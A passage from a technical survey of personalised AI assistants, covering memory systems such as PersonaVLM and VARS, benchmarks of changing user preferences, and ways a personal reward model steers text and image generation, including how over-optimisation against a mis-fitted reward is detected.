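- **Core memory** holds basic facts about the user.
- **Semantic memory** holds general knowledge, including preferences and the people and objects in the user's pictures.
- **Episodic memory** holds dated summaries of conversations.
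- **Procedural memory** holds habits, plans and goals.

When a message arrives, PersonaVLM reads the core memory and checks whether that is enough to answer. If not, it writes a time period and keywords, uses them to search the other three memories, and repeats this until it can answer. It updates its memories afterwards, while the user is idle. For core and procedural memory, it keeps only the latest version, a simple way to handle preferences that have changed.

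PersonaVLM also scores the user on five personality traits, from 1 to 5. After each message it computes

new score = λ × old score + (1 − λ) × score inferred from the message

λ starts low and rises over time, so early messages count for more. Suppose a user's score for neuroticism is 3 and an anxious message suggests 5. With λ = 0.3 the score jumps to 4.4, but with λ = 0.95 it only reaches 3.1. A user who first opens the assistant on a bad day could therefore seem anxious for some time.

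Nie and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and first trained it to imitate 78,000 synthetic examples of storing, searching and answering. They then used GRPO, with a model judge comparing each answer to a reference and checking that it followed from the reasoning:

reward = accuracy × consistency + 0.5 × format

PersonaVLM isn't a personalised reward model, because its reward applies the same rule to every user, but its memory could provide such a model with information about the user.

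The table gives accuracy on Persona-MME, Nie and colleagues' own benchmark of synthetic users, for histories of up to 32,000 and 128,000 tokens.

| Model | History | All questions, 32k | Preference questions, 32k | All questions, 128k | Preference questions, 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Full | 72.4% | 63.1% | 69.2% | 59.1% |
| InternVL3-38B | Full | 71.0% | 66.5% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Full | 64.8% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 52.4% |
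| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Plain retrieval | 61.2% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.3% |
| PersonaVLM | Own memory | 71.5% | 58.1% | 71.1% | 61.5% |

PersonaVLM does well overall for a small model and hardly loses accuracy as histories get longer, but it is weaker on questions about preferences. On the shorter histories, it answered these questions slightly less accurately than its own untrained base model given the full history, and InternVL3-38B beat it on these questions at both lengths. It did best on questions about how the user had changed over time, scoring 88.0% on the longer histories, compared with 76.6% for GPT-4o.

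In open-ended conversation, Gemini-2.5-Pro chose PersonaVLM's answers over GPT-4o's for 79% of 200 questions. Since the users were synthetic and the judge was a model, this is weak evidence that real people would prefer PersonaVLM's answers.

### What ChatGPT and Gemini remember

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's library and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. OpenAI doesn't say there whether ChatGPT infers preferences from pictures or voice recordings.

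Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, and ChatGPT may list sources below a personalised answer. OpenAI warns that neither the summary nor the list is complete. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but doesn't delete the original. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, so a user who wants to remove a fact has to delete it everywhere it appears.

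Google is more open about drawing conclusions from pictures. With the user's permission, Gemini's Personal Intelligence feature works across text, photos and video, and Google lists "insights derived from" the photos and videos among the data it can use. Before connecting Google Photos, users must turn on face grouping, identify their own face and let Google estimate missing locations. Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* adds that the photo app's own assistant may guess the ages and locations of the people who appear most often and infer "insights related to your life". Users can also give this assistant a list of facts to remember. For speech, Google (2026) says in its privacy notice, updated in May, that it collects audio and video recordings from live conversations with Gemini, though collecting a recording doesn't mean inferring a preference from it.

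Woodward says that Gemini tries to explain which connected sources it used, and that users can correct it or regenerate an answer without personalisation. To remove something Gemini has learned from a connected app, a user has to delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app. Doing only one leaves a copy Gemini can still find. After a user deletes a source photo, Gemini's answers may take days to change.

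An assistant can also do damage by applying an accurate inference too widely. MediaPost reports that Google calls this "tunnel vision" and gives the example of a user who loves coffee shops and asks for help planning a trip to Australia. The assistant shouldn't plan the whole itinerary around coffee shops.

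## Updating the reward when a user's preferences change

The longer an assistant keeps a user's history, the more of it may be out of date. Suppose a user of a text assistant has compared answers 20 times and always picked the more detailed one, then picks a short one. How the developer should update the reward model depends on why the user chose differently. Ignoring the choice may leave the assistant following a preference the user no longer has, while reacting to every unexpected choice would keep the reward model from stabilising.

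### Four causes of a surprising choice

| Cause | Evidence that points to it | What to do with the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The user goes back to the detailed answer when the same pair comes up again | Nothing, since ordinary fitting allows for some noise |
| A different situation | The user picks short answers on the phone and detailed ones at a desk | Add the situation as an input |
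| A lasting change | From some date on, the user picks short answers in every situation | Give older choices less weight |
| An earlier wrong inference | Another explanation fits both the old and the new choices | Keep the old choices and refit the model |

Kirk and colleagues' participants contradicted themselves on about 22% of pairs. A user this inconsistent who prefers long answers would still pick a short one by chance about one time in five, but would pick five in a row only about once in 2,000 tries if the choices were independent. Five choices made on one train journey share a situation, so they give the developer little more information than one does.

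*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) gives an example of a preference that depends on the situation, in which a user wants high-caffeine coffee in the morning and low-caffeine coffee in the afternoon. A reward model that ignores the time of day would treat each switch as a change of taste. Discounting older choices would not help, because the model would then favour low-caffeine coffee the next morning.

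An earlier wrong inference is the easiest cause to mistake for a change in preference. A user who kept choosing long answers may never have cared about length, but wanted worked examples, which only the long answers contained. When a short answer includes an example, the user picks it and seems to have changed preference. Forgetting the old choices would then discard good evidence that the user wants examples. The developer can check by offering a short answer with an example against a long one without. Such mistakes are likely when users only hint at what they want. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested language models on simulated users whose preferences never changed, and the models followed those preferences less well when the users implied them than when they stated them.

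### How much a life event proves

A new job or a move to another city is weak evidence of a lasting change in a user's preferences. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Each time, participants named a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated, on a seven-point scale, six preferences it might affect. Two weeks later they rated the same six again. An event counted as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 events that went ahead, 17.5% met this criterion (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). With a cut-off of two points, the figure would have been 45.7%.

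The 17.5% may overstate the effect of the events, because some ratings would have changed anyway. The calculation leaves out events that participants reported cancelling or postponing, which would have made a useful comparison. The sample is also unusual, since 87% of participants worked in data annotation or AI training.

These figures still give a rough starting point. When an event did change preferences, an average of 2.6 of the six ratings moved, so the chance that an event changed any particular rating in this way was about 0.175 × 2.6 / 6 = 8%. Suppose our user mentions a new job, and take 8% as the probability that they now want short answers. Suppose too that a user who has changed picks the short answer 90% of the time, and one who hasn't picks it 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one short choice raises the probability of a change to 28%, two raise it to 64% and three to 89%. Without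 the new job, a developer might start from 1%, and three short choices would raise that only to 48%. The event alone doesn't establish a change, but it reduces the number of surprising choices needed to do so.

### Forgetting old choices

The simplest way to follow a lasting change is to let old choices fade. The developer multiplies the loss for each choice by

weight = 2^(−a / h)

where a is the number of choices the user has made since then, and h is the half-life. With h = 5, a choice loses half its weight every five comparisons.

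Suppose a user chose detailed answers 20 times and then short answers 5 times, and the answers differ only in length. With equal weights, the old choices make up 80% of the total weight, so a model fitted without a penalty gives the user an 80% chance of picking the detailed answer. With a half-life of five choices, the old choices have a total weight of 3.62 and the recent ones 3.86, so the old share falls to 48%. The model then gives the two answers almost equal chances, which is reasonable after five recent choices. Five more choices of short answers would lower the old share to 24%, compared with 67% under equal weights.

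Users who haven't changed pay for this, because their old choices were still good evidence. A standard measure of how much information remains is the effective number of comparisons:

effective number = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For 25 comparisons and a half-life of 5 comparisons, the effective sample size is 7.48² / 4.13 = 13.6, so the weighted comparisons carry about as much information as 13.6 equally weighted ones.

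| Half-life | Old preference's share of the evidence | Effective number of comparisons, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 80% | 25 |
| 10 comparisons | 64% | 20.2 |
| 5 comparisons | 48% | 13.6 |
| 2 comparisons | 18% | 5.8 |

A short half-life also limits what the model can learn. With h = 5, the effective number of choices never rises above about 14.4, however many the user makes. That may be enough to fit one or two user weights, but not the 50 that PAT fits for images. Most people's broad preferences also seem to last, as Kirk and colleagues found when they followed up with their participants. A developer could therefore use a long half-life by default and shorten it only for a dimension on which surprises continue, so that a new taste for short answers doesn't erase what the model has learned about the user's sense of humour.

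Counting age in comparisons can also preserve outdated preferences. Someone who stops liking sushi may stop ordering it, and without new choices about sushi, the old ones never fade. Counting age in days solves this, but a user who returns from a long break then has to start almost from scratch. Either way, forgetting should apply to the user's own deviation from the average weights. As the personal evidence fades, the penalty on large deviations then pulls the user's weights back towards the average. The fast updates of P-TTT, the test-time training method, would need similar fading.

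### VARS: a slow vector and a fast one

A single half-life has to serve both passing moods and settled tastes. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) introduces VARS, a system for text assistants that instead gives each user two vectors. The long-term vector lasts across sessions, and the short-term vector starts at zero in each session.

The vectors act on a memory of written preferences. A small language model reads the conversation and stores each preference it finds as a card with a condition and an action, such as "solving algebra: show each step". VARS also describes each card by 256 numbers, v. When the user asks something, a ranking model scores the cards for relevance, and VARS adds a personal bonus:

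bonus = (2 × z_long + 5 × z_short) · v

The three cards with the highest totals go into the assistant's prompt, along with up to ten preferences that apply to everything.

VARS learns from the user's next message, without asking for a rating. Words such as "incorrect" or "redo" give a reward of −1, and words such as "thanks" give up to +1. The update is

change = g × (reward − baseline) × (v_used − v_expected)

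z_long ← z_long + 0.01 × change

z_short ← 0.9 × z_short + 0.05 × change

The baseline is a running average of this user's rewards, v_used is the average of the cards in the prompt, and v_expected is the average that the current scores would predict. A reward above the baseline moves both of the user's vectors towards the cards that VARS used, and a reward below it moves them away. The number g estimates how much of the reward was due to the choice of cards. If the user complains and no retrieved card resembles the question, g is 0.9. If the user complains even though a relevant card was retrieved, g is only 0.2, because the language model probably failed to follow the card.

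Suppose v_used exceeds v_expected by 0.5 on one coordinate and the user writes "redo". With a baseline of 0 and g of 0.9, the change is −0.45. The long-term vector moves by −0.0045 and the short-term vector by −0.0225. These are multiplied by 2 and 5 respectively, so they change the combined vector by −0.009 and −0.1125. Nearly all of the immediate effect is therefore short-term. The short-term part halves about every 6.6 turns and disappears when the session ends, leaving the −0.009. The long-term vector never fades, so it can follow a lasting change in preferences only when new feedback outweighs the old.

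Hao and colleagues tested VARS on 60 simulated users with an average of 43 preferences each, such as putting the answer before the explanation. Each user had 60 sessions of up to ten turns on maths and coding problems. Reflection, a competing method, writes a summary after every session and adds it to later prompts.

| Method | Problems solved | Sessions that ran out of turns | Words from the user, in tokens per session |
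|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54.3% | 29.2% | 232.9 |
| Reflection | 54.4% | 28.8% | 207.5 |
| Same cards, without the user vectors | 52.0% | 44.3% | 188.4 |
| VARS | 55.2% | 26.4% | 193.6 |

The gain was mainly in efficiency. Users typed 7% less than with Reflection and fewer sessions ran out of turns, but the difference in problems solved could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). The result for running out of turns is also fragile, because Hao and colleagues report p = 0.046 from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.09.

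It is also unclear how much the long-term vector contributed. After 60 sessions, its average length was only 0.0033. If the cards' vectors have a length of about 1, as is common, the long-term vector could change a card's score by at most 0.007, which matters only when two cards are almost tied. More importantly, the simulated users kept the same preferences throughout, so the experiment does not test whether VARS can adapt when a user's preferences change. It does show that a system can learn from complaints and thanks.

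The model that writes the cards is a likely source of wrong inferences. In a held-out test, it found 97.5% of the preferences, but only 37.7% of those it recorded were correct. VARS relies on the ranking to filter out the incorrect ones. If a system kept such cards for years, many apparent changes in a user's taste would be corrections of preferences the user never had.

### HorizonBench: when a life event replaces an earlier statement

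HorizonBench tests whether models notice a change that the user never announces. Li and colleagues generated six months of text conversation for each of 360 simulated users, about 4,300 turns per user:

1. A program keeps a graph of the user's preferences, with links between related ones, such as diet, choice of restaurant and plans with friends.
2. Each life event has a 15% chance of changing preferences, a rate chosen to fit the survey of real people. When it does, the program selects two to five linked preferences, and a language model writes an event that would plausibly change them, with a new value for each.
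3. The user mentions the event in a short conversation without stating the new preferences. Later conversations may or may not reveal them.
4. At the end, the model has to choose among five replies to a new message. One fits the user's current preference and, if that preference has changed, another usually fits the old one.

In one example, a restaurant owner going through a break-up likes to be comforted with stories. After several events, including a fire at her restaurant, she prefers step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate, she asks for a confidence boost. The reply based on her old preference describes a lone advocate walking through Philadelphia at dawn, while the correct reply, based on her new one, lists three steps for the next day.

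The 25 models in HorizonBench's main test averaged 26.3%, where random guessing would score 20%. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8%, and ten scored below chance. Guo and colleagues warn that multiple-choice options can give away the answer. To guard against this, Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models all got wrong without the history. Many of the remaining questions have wrong options that look attractive, so models can score below chance, and the scores don't show how often models would fail in ordinary use.

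If models chose evenly among the four wrong options, they would pick the outdated preference in 25% of their errors. All 25 models picked it more often than that, though the average was only slightly higher, at 29.2%. Accuracy was also only 2.7 points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones, so most of the difficulty in the main test did not come from preferences changing.

A smaller experiment with newer models gives stronger evidence of a failure to update. Li and colleagues used 200 questions about changed preferences and varied the input to the models.

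| What the model reads | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The same, plus a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Stating the change in preference helped the models, but removing everything irrelevant did not, so the length of the history was not the main obstacle. When the models had only the relevant conversations, 52% of GPT-6 Astra's errors and 56% of Gemini's were choices of the outdated preference. People found it much easier to infer the new preference. In a separate check on 60 questions, annotators read the life-event conversation and the old preference, and a majority identified the intended new preference 87% of the time.

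Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.2% when it received keyword search results instead of the full history. The search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, compared with 22.1% for turns picked at random, because a conversation about a fire, for example, shares few words with a request for encouragement.

Recording the preference each user showed most often would have been a reasonable start, because in about two thirds of the histories the new preference appeared in more conversations than the old one. This comparison relies on the generator's records of each user's preferences, which no real assistant has, but it suggests that a system that keeps a dated tally of preferences could outperform one that rereads the whole history each time.

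### When to act, ask or wait

Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, asked how people want an assistant to respond when the evidence about a user's preferences is unclear. They distinguish preferences that are established, uncertain or revised. For example, a user who says she likes savoury food has an established preference. It becomes uncertain when she mentions exploring local bakeries, and revised when she says she now enjoys something sweet. Annotators read 500 dialogues in five languages, with three annotators per dialogue, and chose between replies that followed different strategies.

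| Strategy | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the old preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Ask for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Check that the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offer options without committing | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Switch to the new evidence | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

The annotators agreed that the assistant should not carry on as before, but they disagreed about what it should do instead. Even after a revision, only about a quarter preferred that it simply switch.

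Dey and colleagues then had eight language models write their own replies. The replies used an acceptable strategy 83.1% of the time for established preferences, 36.9% for uncertain ones and 47.9% for revised ones. Most of the failures came from acting on the old preference. When the models only had to pick a suitable reply from four, two of them acceptable, they succeeded more than 80% of the time for all three kinds of preference. When told which strategy to use, they carried it out on 95% of turns. The difficulty was in choosing a strategy unprompted, and extra instructions didn't reliably fix it. Adding examples to the prompt raised the score for revised preferences by 4.7 points but lowered it for established ones by 3.4.

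Training with GRPO and a reward for suitable, acceptable and well-written replies worked better, improving four open-weight models from 48.0% to 55.5% on average. The average rose to 65.5% with an additional reward, which compared the strategy a probe read from the model's internal activations with the strategies people had preferred in that state.

The assistant can choose among these strategies using the probability p that the user now wants short answers. If it acts on the more likely preference, it will be wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. If a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and a question has a penalty of 0.2, asking is better when the probability of being wrong is above 0.2. For the user with the new job, p is 8% before any surprising choice, so the assistant should keep giving detailed answers. After one short choice p rises to 28%, and after two to 64%, so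 the assistant should ask in both cases. After three, p is 89% and the assistant should switch to short answers.

Waiting means keeping the old preference until the user's next few choices show whether to update it. Dey and colleagues do not include this among their strategies. Waiting makes sense when mistakes do little harm and the user will soon compare answers anyway. Showing a short and a detailed answer side by side is often better than waiting or asking, because the user gets a useful answer and the developer gets a preference pair.

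### Preferences that appear, shift and disappear

VitaBench 2.0 tests whether assistants that order deliveries, book travel and find local services can keep up with changes in a user's preferences. Its 56 hand-written users have more than 2,000 preferences between them. Preferences appear, shift or disappear between tasks, and the assistant must infer these changes from conversations and records of searches, orders and reviews. One user who liked fruit tea in general says that only watermelon still tastes refreshing. Other changes leave no direct evidence, such as when pregnancy-related preferences lapse after the pregnancy ends. The records also include irrelevant purchases and brief fluctuations that the assistant should ignore.

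The best of 27 model configurations, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on, completed 50.3% of tasks on average with the full history, but only 33.7% on all four attempts. Most models did worse with plain retrieval, but 14 of the 27 did slightly better with notes they maintained themselves. The six strongest all did worse with notes, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 45.4%. Chen and colleagues' statement that most models did worse when they had to rely on a memory therefore holds for plain retrieval but not for notes.

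Even when Chen and colleagues supplied the user's true current preferences, the Claude models averaged only 51.2%, so tracking changes in preferences is just part of the problem. The models did worse on tasks that required asking the user a question first, such as asking when the meeting is before ordering the coffee. They averaged 27.4% on these, compared with 46.0% on the other personalised tasks. Chen and colleagues don't report separate results for preferences that appeared, shifted or disappeared. Disappearances may well be the hardest to handle, because the assistant has to notice that something has stopped happening.

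### From an updated memory to an updated reward

None of these four projects updates a model that scores outputs for one user.

| Work | What it updates | What it works with |
|---|---|---|
| VARS | A text memory and the vectors that rank its entries | Text, simulated users |
| HorizonBench | Nothing in the main test; notes or a memory in side experiments | Text, simulated users |
| Dey and colleagues | The assistant's general strategy, through training | Text, simulated users |
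| VitaBench 2.0 | The assistant's memory | Text and activity records, hand-written users |

HorizonBench comes closest in theory. It defines a reward that depends on the user's current state and treats each question as a test of whether the model ranks replies by that reward, but Li and colleagues don't train a reward model. None of the four includes images or audio. PersonaVLM stores pictures as well as text, but it, too, updates only its memory.

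VARS's two speeds would carry over easily to a reward model with user weights:

r_u(c, x) = (G_m + b_long,m + b_short,m) · s(c, x)

As before, each modality m has separate weights, and G_m denotes the average user's weights. The long-term deviation would be estimated from all of the user's choices, with older ones discounted using a long half-life, and the short-term deviation from the current session. The developer could also use a memory to flag events such as a new job, then shorten the half-life for the affected dimensions and show the user one or two well-chosen comparisons.

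Testing this would require the same people to compare an assistant's texts, pictures and spoken answers repeatedly over months. The developer would also have to check that the assistant's own outputs had not caused the change in preferences. Li and colleagues' 13 weeks of ratings are the closest available data, but they cover topics such as spicy food and crowded places rather than anything an assistant produced.

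## Using the reward to change what the assistant produces

A developer can use a personal score to improve outputs by choosing among finished outputs, steering the generator or retraining it. These methods differ in what they store for each user, how much compute each request takes, and how much a wrong reward harms the outputs.

### Choosing an output or rewriting the prompt

Best-of-n shows the user the highest-scoring of n candidates. It needs only the user's weights and works for text, images, audio and video. But it can only choose from what the generator produces, so if all 16 candidates are photographs, a user who loves watercolours still gets a photograph.

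Rewriting the prompt solves this by asking for a watercolour. Lee and colleagues trained a language model to do this for images, using their personalised reward model, PIGReward:

1. The rewriter expands a short prompt in two different ways.
2. The image generator SDXL draws a picture from each version.
3. PIGReward uses the user's past choices to pick the picture that this user would prefer.
4. The two prompts become a preference pair, and DPO trains the rewriter on many such pairs.

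The rewriter receives information about the user along with the prompt, so one rewriter can serve all users. Once it is trained, producing an image requires only a little extra text generation.

Lee and colleagues compared pictures made from their rewriter's prompts with pictures made from the original prompts and from those of Promptist, which rewrites prompts for general appeal. Their rewriter's pictures were clearly better, whether judged by PIGReward or by the people who had annotated PIGBench. The annotators' judgements are much better evidence than PIGReward's, which are weak because the rewriter was trained to do well on PIGReward, whereas the annotators were judging prompts rewritten using their own past choices. A further comparison with prompts rewritten for a different annotator would have shown how much of the improvement came from personalisation.

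Image editing can work the same way. *Personalized Image Editing in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collaborative Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a language model that writes editing instructions. Its input represents each user with "soft prompt tokens", lists of numbers used in place of words. Training also draws on the choices of similar users, which should help when a user has made few of their own.

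PASTA, the agent that refines a picture over five turns, rewrites the prompt after each choice the user makes. Nabati and colleagues treat the rewrites as a sequence of decisions and train the agent by reinforcement learning, so an early rewrite can be worthwhile for what it makes possible later. Their simulated users combine a model of how much people value the images with a model of which images they choose. PASTA needs no stored profile because it can learn from the current session. It requires several rounds of images and some of the user's time, but the user can correct a wrong guess on the next turn.

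### Training the generator to take the user as input

A prompt can convey only preferences that the user can put into words and the generator can follow. *Premier* (2026) argues that image generators often fail to follow written descriptions of preferences, so it learns a list of numbers for each user instead. Two small networks combine this list with each word of the prompt and compute a separate adjustment for that word. A taste for muted colours could therefore affect "dress" more than "sky".

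*ICG* (2026), a system for generating cover images, adds information about the user inside the generator's cross-attention layers. In these layers, each part of the picture draws on the relevant parts of the prompt. ICG adds a second source:

output = Attention(Q, K_text, V_text) + Attention(Q, K_user, V_user)

Q comes from the picture, and each pair of K and V comes from either the prompt or the user. Training updates only the layers that produce K_user and V_user. The original generator stays frozen, which helps preserve its general abilities.

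PPD, which Meihua Dang and co-authors presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025, gets its information about the user from a vision-language model. In the version that Bai and colleagues reproduced, this model has 72 billion parameters and processes four of the user's past image pairs. Its internal representation of the user's preferences becomes an extra input to the image generator, which is fine-tuned to use it. The developer can store this representation, so a later request takes about as much computation as generating an ordinary image. Fine-tuning takes much more, and has to be repeated for every new generator.

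### Optimising the starting noise

PAT, the method that gives each user weights over 50 visual dimensions, leaves the generator unchanged. Stable Diffusion 3.5 makes a picture by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. In Bai and colleagues' set-up, the same prompt and starting noise always give the same picture, so PAT can search for noise that leads to a picture with a higher personal reward:

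noise ← noise + step size × gradient of r_u(c, picture made from the noise)

The gradient shows how to change each number in the noise to raise the score. To compute it, PAT generates the whole picture, scores it and works backwards through the generator. It repeats this 30 times with a step size of 0.005. A single picture therefore takes 30 complete generations and 30 backward passes, which probably need at least as much compute as generating 60 ordinary pictures.

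Bai and colleagues generated ten pictures for each of their 631 real Pick-a-Pic users and compared them with pictures from the unmodified generator. They did the same for PPD and for a simpler method that adds a written profile to the prompt.

| Method | User information | Share of comparisons won against the unmodified generator |
|---|---|---|
| PAT | Weights fitted to the user's training pairs | 63.0% |
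| PPD, as reproduced by Bai and colleagues | Four past pairs | 58.5% |
| Written profile added to the prompt | Profile written from four past pairs | 55.7% |

GPT-5.5, not the users, judged the pictures. It read ten of a user's past choices, wrote a profile of their taste and picked the picture that fitted the profile better. It was told to ignore picture quality, which real users care about. The 63.0% therefore measures agreement with GPT-5.5's profile of the user, and the users might choose differently.

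General quality did not improve. PAT's pictures won 52.0% of comparisons on one automatic measure of general preference, 47.6% on PickScore (the shared reward model for images), 49.1% on a measure of how well a picture matches its caption, and 45.4% on an aesthetic score. Bai and colleagues conclude that PAT's gain came from a better match to individual taste. That is plausible, but the test didn't check it directly, because it included no pictures optimised for a different user or for the average user.

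The comparison also favours PAT. PAT had more than 60 training pairs for most users, while PPD used only four, so some of PAT's lead may come from having more data. The comparison omits best-of-n sampling. With the compute PAT uses for one picture, a developer could generate about 60 ordinary ones and show the user the one with the highest personal reward. Unless PAT beats this baseline, there is little reason to optimise the noise.

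### Switching between shared adapters

Text assistants can switch between a few stored answering styles. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained four adapters, each a small set of extra weights for the same frozen language model. Two control tone (warm or impersonal) and two control length (concise or thorough).

During training, the adapter answered a request and a larger model suggested changes. The frozen model was then given this critique and a description of the target style, and computed the probabilities of possible next words at each point in the answer. The adapter learned to match those probabilities without access to the critique or the description. Training excluded answers that needed no changes.

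A small classifier, the router, reads each request and chooses at most one tone and one length. If it chooses one of each, the system combines the adapters with these coefficients:

chosen adapter: 1/4 + λ/2; its opposite: 1/4 − λ/2

Here λ sets the strength of the preference. With λ = 1 for both tone and length, a warm and concise answer uses 0.75 of the warm adapter, 0.75 of the concise one and −0.25 of each of their opposites. This combination beat the warm adapter alone in 89% of comparisons and the concise one alone in 72%. These figures count ties as half a win and include only requests that the router interpreted correctly. Other combinations worked less well. For example, impersonal and concise together scored only 51% and 53% against the two separate adapters.

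The main comparison was with a system that used the same router but put a description of the style in the prompt. The adapters had a win rate of 61.7% on 499 requests scored by a model judge. Three volunteers judged 96 of these comparisons, and the adapters won 43, lost 31 and tied 22, a win rate of 56.3% with ties counted as half a win. In a separate tutoring experiment with simulated students, the adapters' win rate was 56.0% over 100 comparisons judged by the volunteers. Either human result could be due to chance.

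The requests came from real PRISM participants, but Shen and colleagues assigned each request a style and had a model reword it to hint at that style. The system stores nothing about the user and has no personal reward. A developer could add a personal reward, use it to score the available combinations on the user's past requests, and store the combination that scores highest.

*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a lighter method for a text assistant that offers help unprompted. When a user rejects a suggestion and explains what they wanted, the system compares the model's internal activations for the two texts. It stores the average difference for each of five categories, such as timing and tone, and adds a multiple of it to the activations when writing later suggestions. In tests with simulated users, most of the improvement came from training shared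 by all users, which raised the untuned model's average interaction quality from 0.80 to 0.92. Adapting to individuals with either this method or DPO then raised it to 0.94.

### When a higher score means a worse output

Over-optimisation happens when outputs keep scoring higher on a reward model because they exploit its errors, while the user likes them no better or even less. A personal reward model fitted to a few pairs is especially vulnerable because its errors are large.

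In the earlier example, a user twice chose a warmer, less detailed picture, and fitting with a weak penalty gave weights of 2.43 for warmth and −0.22 for detail. Suppose the user's true weights are 0.5 for warmth and 1 for detail. The user was then indifferent in both comparisons and had a one-in-four chance of choosing the warmer picture both times. The assistant now generates four candidates.

| Picture | Warmth | Detail | True value to the user | Fitted score | Overestimate |
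|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −1.22 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.05 | 1.04 | −0.01 |
| C | 1 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 2.39 | 1.69 |
| D | 2 | −1 | 0.00 | 5.08 | 5.08 |

If the assistant generates only A and B, it shows B, the best of the four. If it also generates C, it shows C. If it generates all four, it shows D. The user values D least, but D gets the highest score because the reward model overestimates it most. The average user's weights, 0 for warmth and 1 for detail, would have selected A, which is nearly as good as B. Weights that kept only a quarter of this user's fitted deviation from the average would have selected B.

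Even errors unrelated to the true values can account for most of the apparent gain. Suppose the true values and the errors are independent and normally distributed, but the errors have twice the standard deviation. The highest-scoring of 16 candidates will then, on average, score 3.95 standard deviations of true value above the mean, but its true value will be only 0.79 above the mean. Adding more candidates would still help slightly in this case. It does harm in the example above because the error grows as pictures become warmer.

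How much optimisation a reward can support depends on how much data it was fitted on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit for a simplified model in which each possible answer has an independent value:

average gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread in true value, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. K is the KL divergence between the optimised outputs and the generator's usual ones. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit but can still exploit errors.

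For best-of-n, K is at most ln n − 1 + 1/n. If p is 0.1, a reward fitted on 20 comparisons reaches the limit set by its data at about 13 candidates, and one fitted on 200 comparisons at about 110. These numbers are only a rough guide for a personal reward, because the simplified model assumes that a comparison gives no information about other answers, whereas a user's weights generalise to other answers through dimensions learned from all users. In Aouad and colleagues' text experiments, which used a large reward model in place of people, a formula of this kind explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance, but the experiments did not test personal rewards.

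The methods expose the user to this problem in different ways.

| Method | Stored per user | Cost per request | Risk of over-optimising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | User weights | n outputs and n scores | Grows with n, but every candidate is an ordinary output |
| Prompt rewriting (Lee and colleagues) | Past choices | One rewrite and one picture | Arises mainly in training; the user can read the rewritten prompt |
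| Noise optimisation (Bai and colleagues) | 50 user weights | 30 generations and 30 backward passes | High with many or large steps, because the gradient can lead straight to the reward's errors |
| Shared adapters (Shen and colleagues) | Nothing | One output and a small classifier | Low when switching, because there are few combinations |
| Generator conditioned on the user (PPD) | A representation of past choices | About one picture | Arises in training; correcting it may mean retraining |

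PAT's small steps probably protect it to some extent. Each step changes each number in the noise by roughly 0.005 at most, so 30 steps change it by at most about 0.15, while the numbers are typically about 1 in size. A developer who raised the step size to strengthen personalisation would lose this protection.

### Catching it before the user does

A developer can't detect over-optimisation from the personal reward alone, because it rises whether or not the outputs improve. The developer also needs to track a second measure as optimisation increases, for example from 2 candidates to 4, 8 and 16. If the personal reward keeps rising while the second measure levels off or falls, optimisation has gone too far.

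*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses a good form of this check for text. Reward models chose the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two separate reward models measured how much better the chosen answers were than a random pick from the same eight. Those two judges were shared across users, so they couldn't detect a mistake about one user's taste. For a personal reward, the developer can split the user's pairs in half, fit a set of weights to each half, optimise with one set and check with the other. But both sets rely on the same dimensions. If an odd texture inflates the warmth score, both will overrate outputs with that texture, and detecting the error will require a different model or a person.

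General quality scores help detect broken pictures, but not wrong guesses about a user's taste. Picture D could be a good picture that this user doesn't want.

When the checks find a problem, the developer can optimise less or make the reward more reliable. *PIRA* (2025) lists methods of both kinds, including limiting how far the generator may move and averaging several reward models. For a personal reward, the simplest remedy is to increase the penalty on differences between the user's weights and the average weights.

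The most direct check is to show the user an optimised output and an ordinary one without saying which is which. Their choice also provides a new preference pair from the region where the reward is most likely to be wrong. In the example, the fitted weights give picture D a 98% chance of beating B, but the user would choose B about three times in four. If the user chooses B, one gradient step of size 1, ignoring the small penalty, changes the weights from (2.43, −0.22) to (0.96, 1.55). The assistant would then select B from the same four pictures.

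## Testing whether the reward model predicts this particular user

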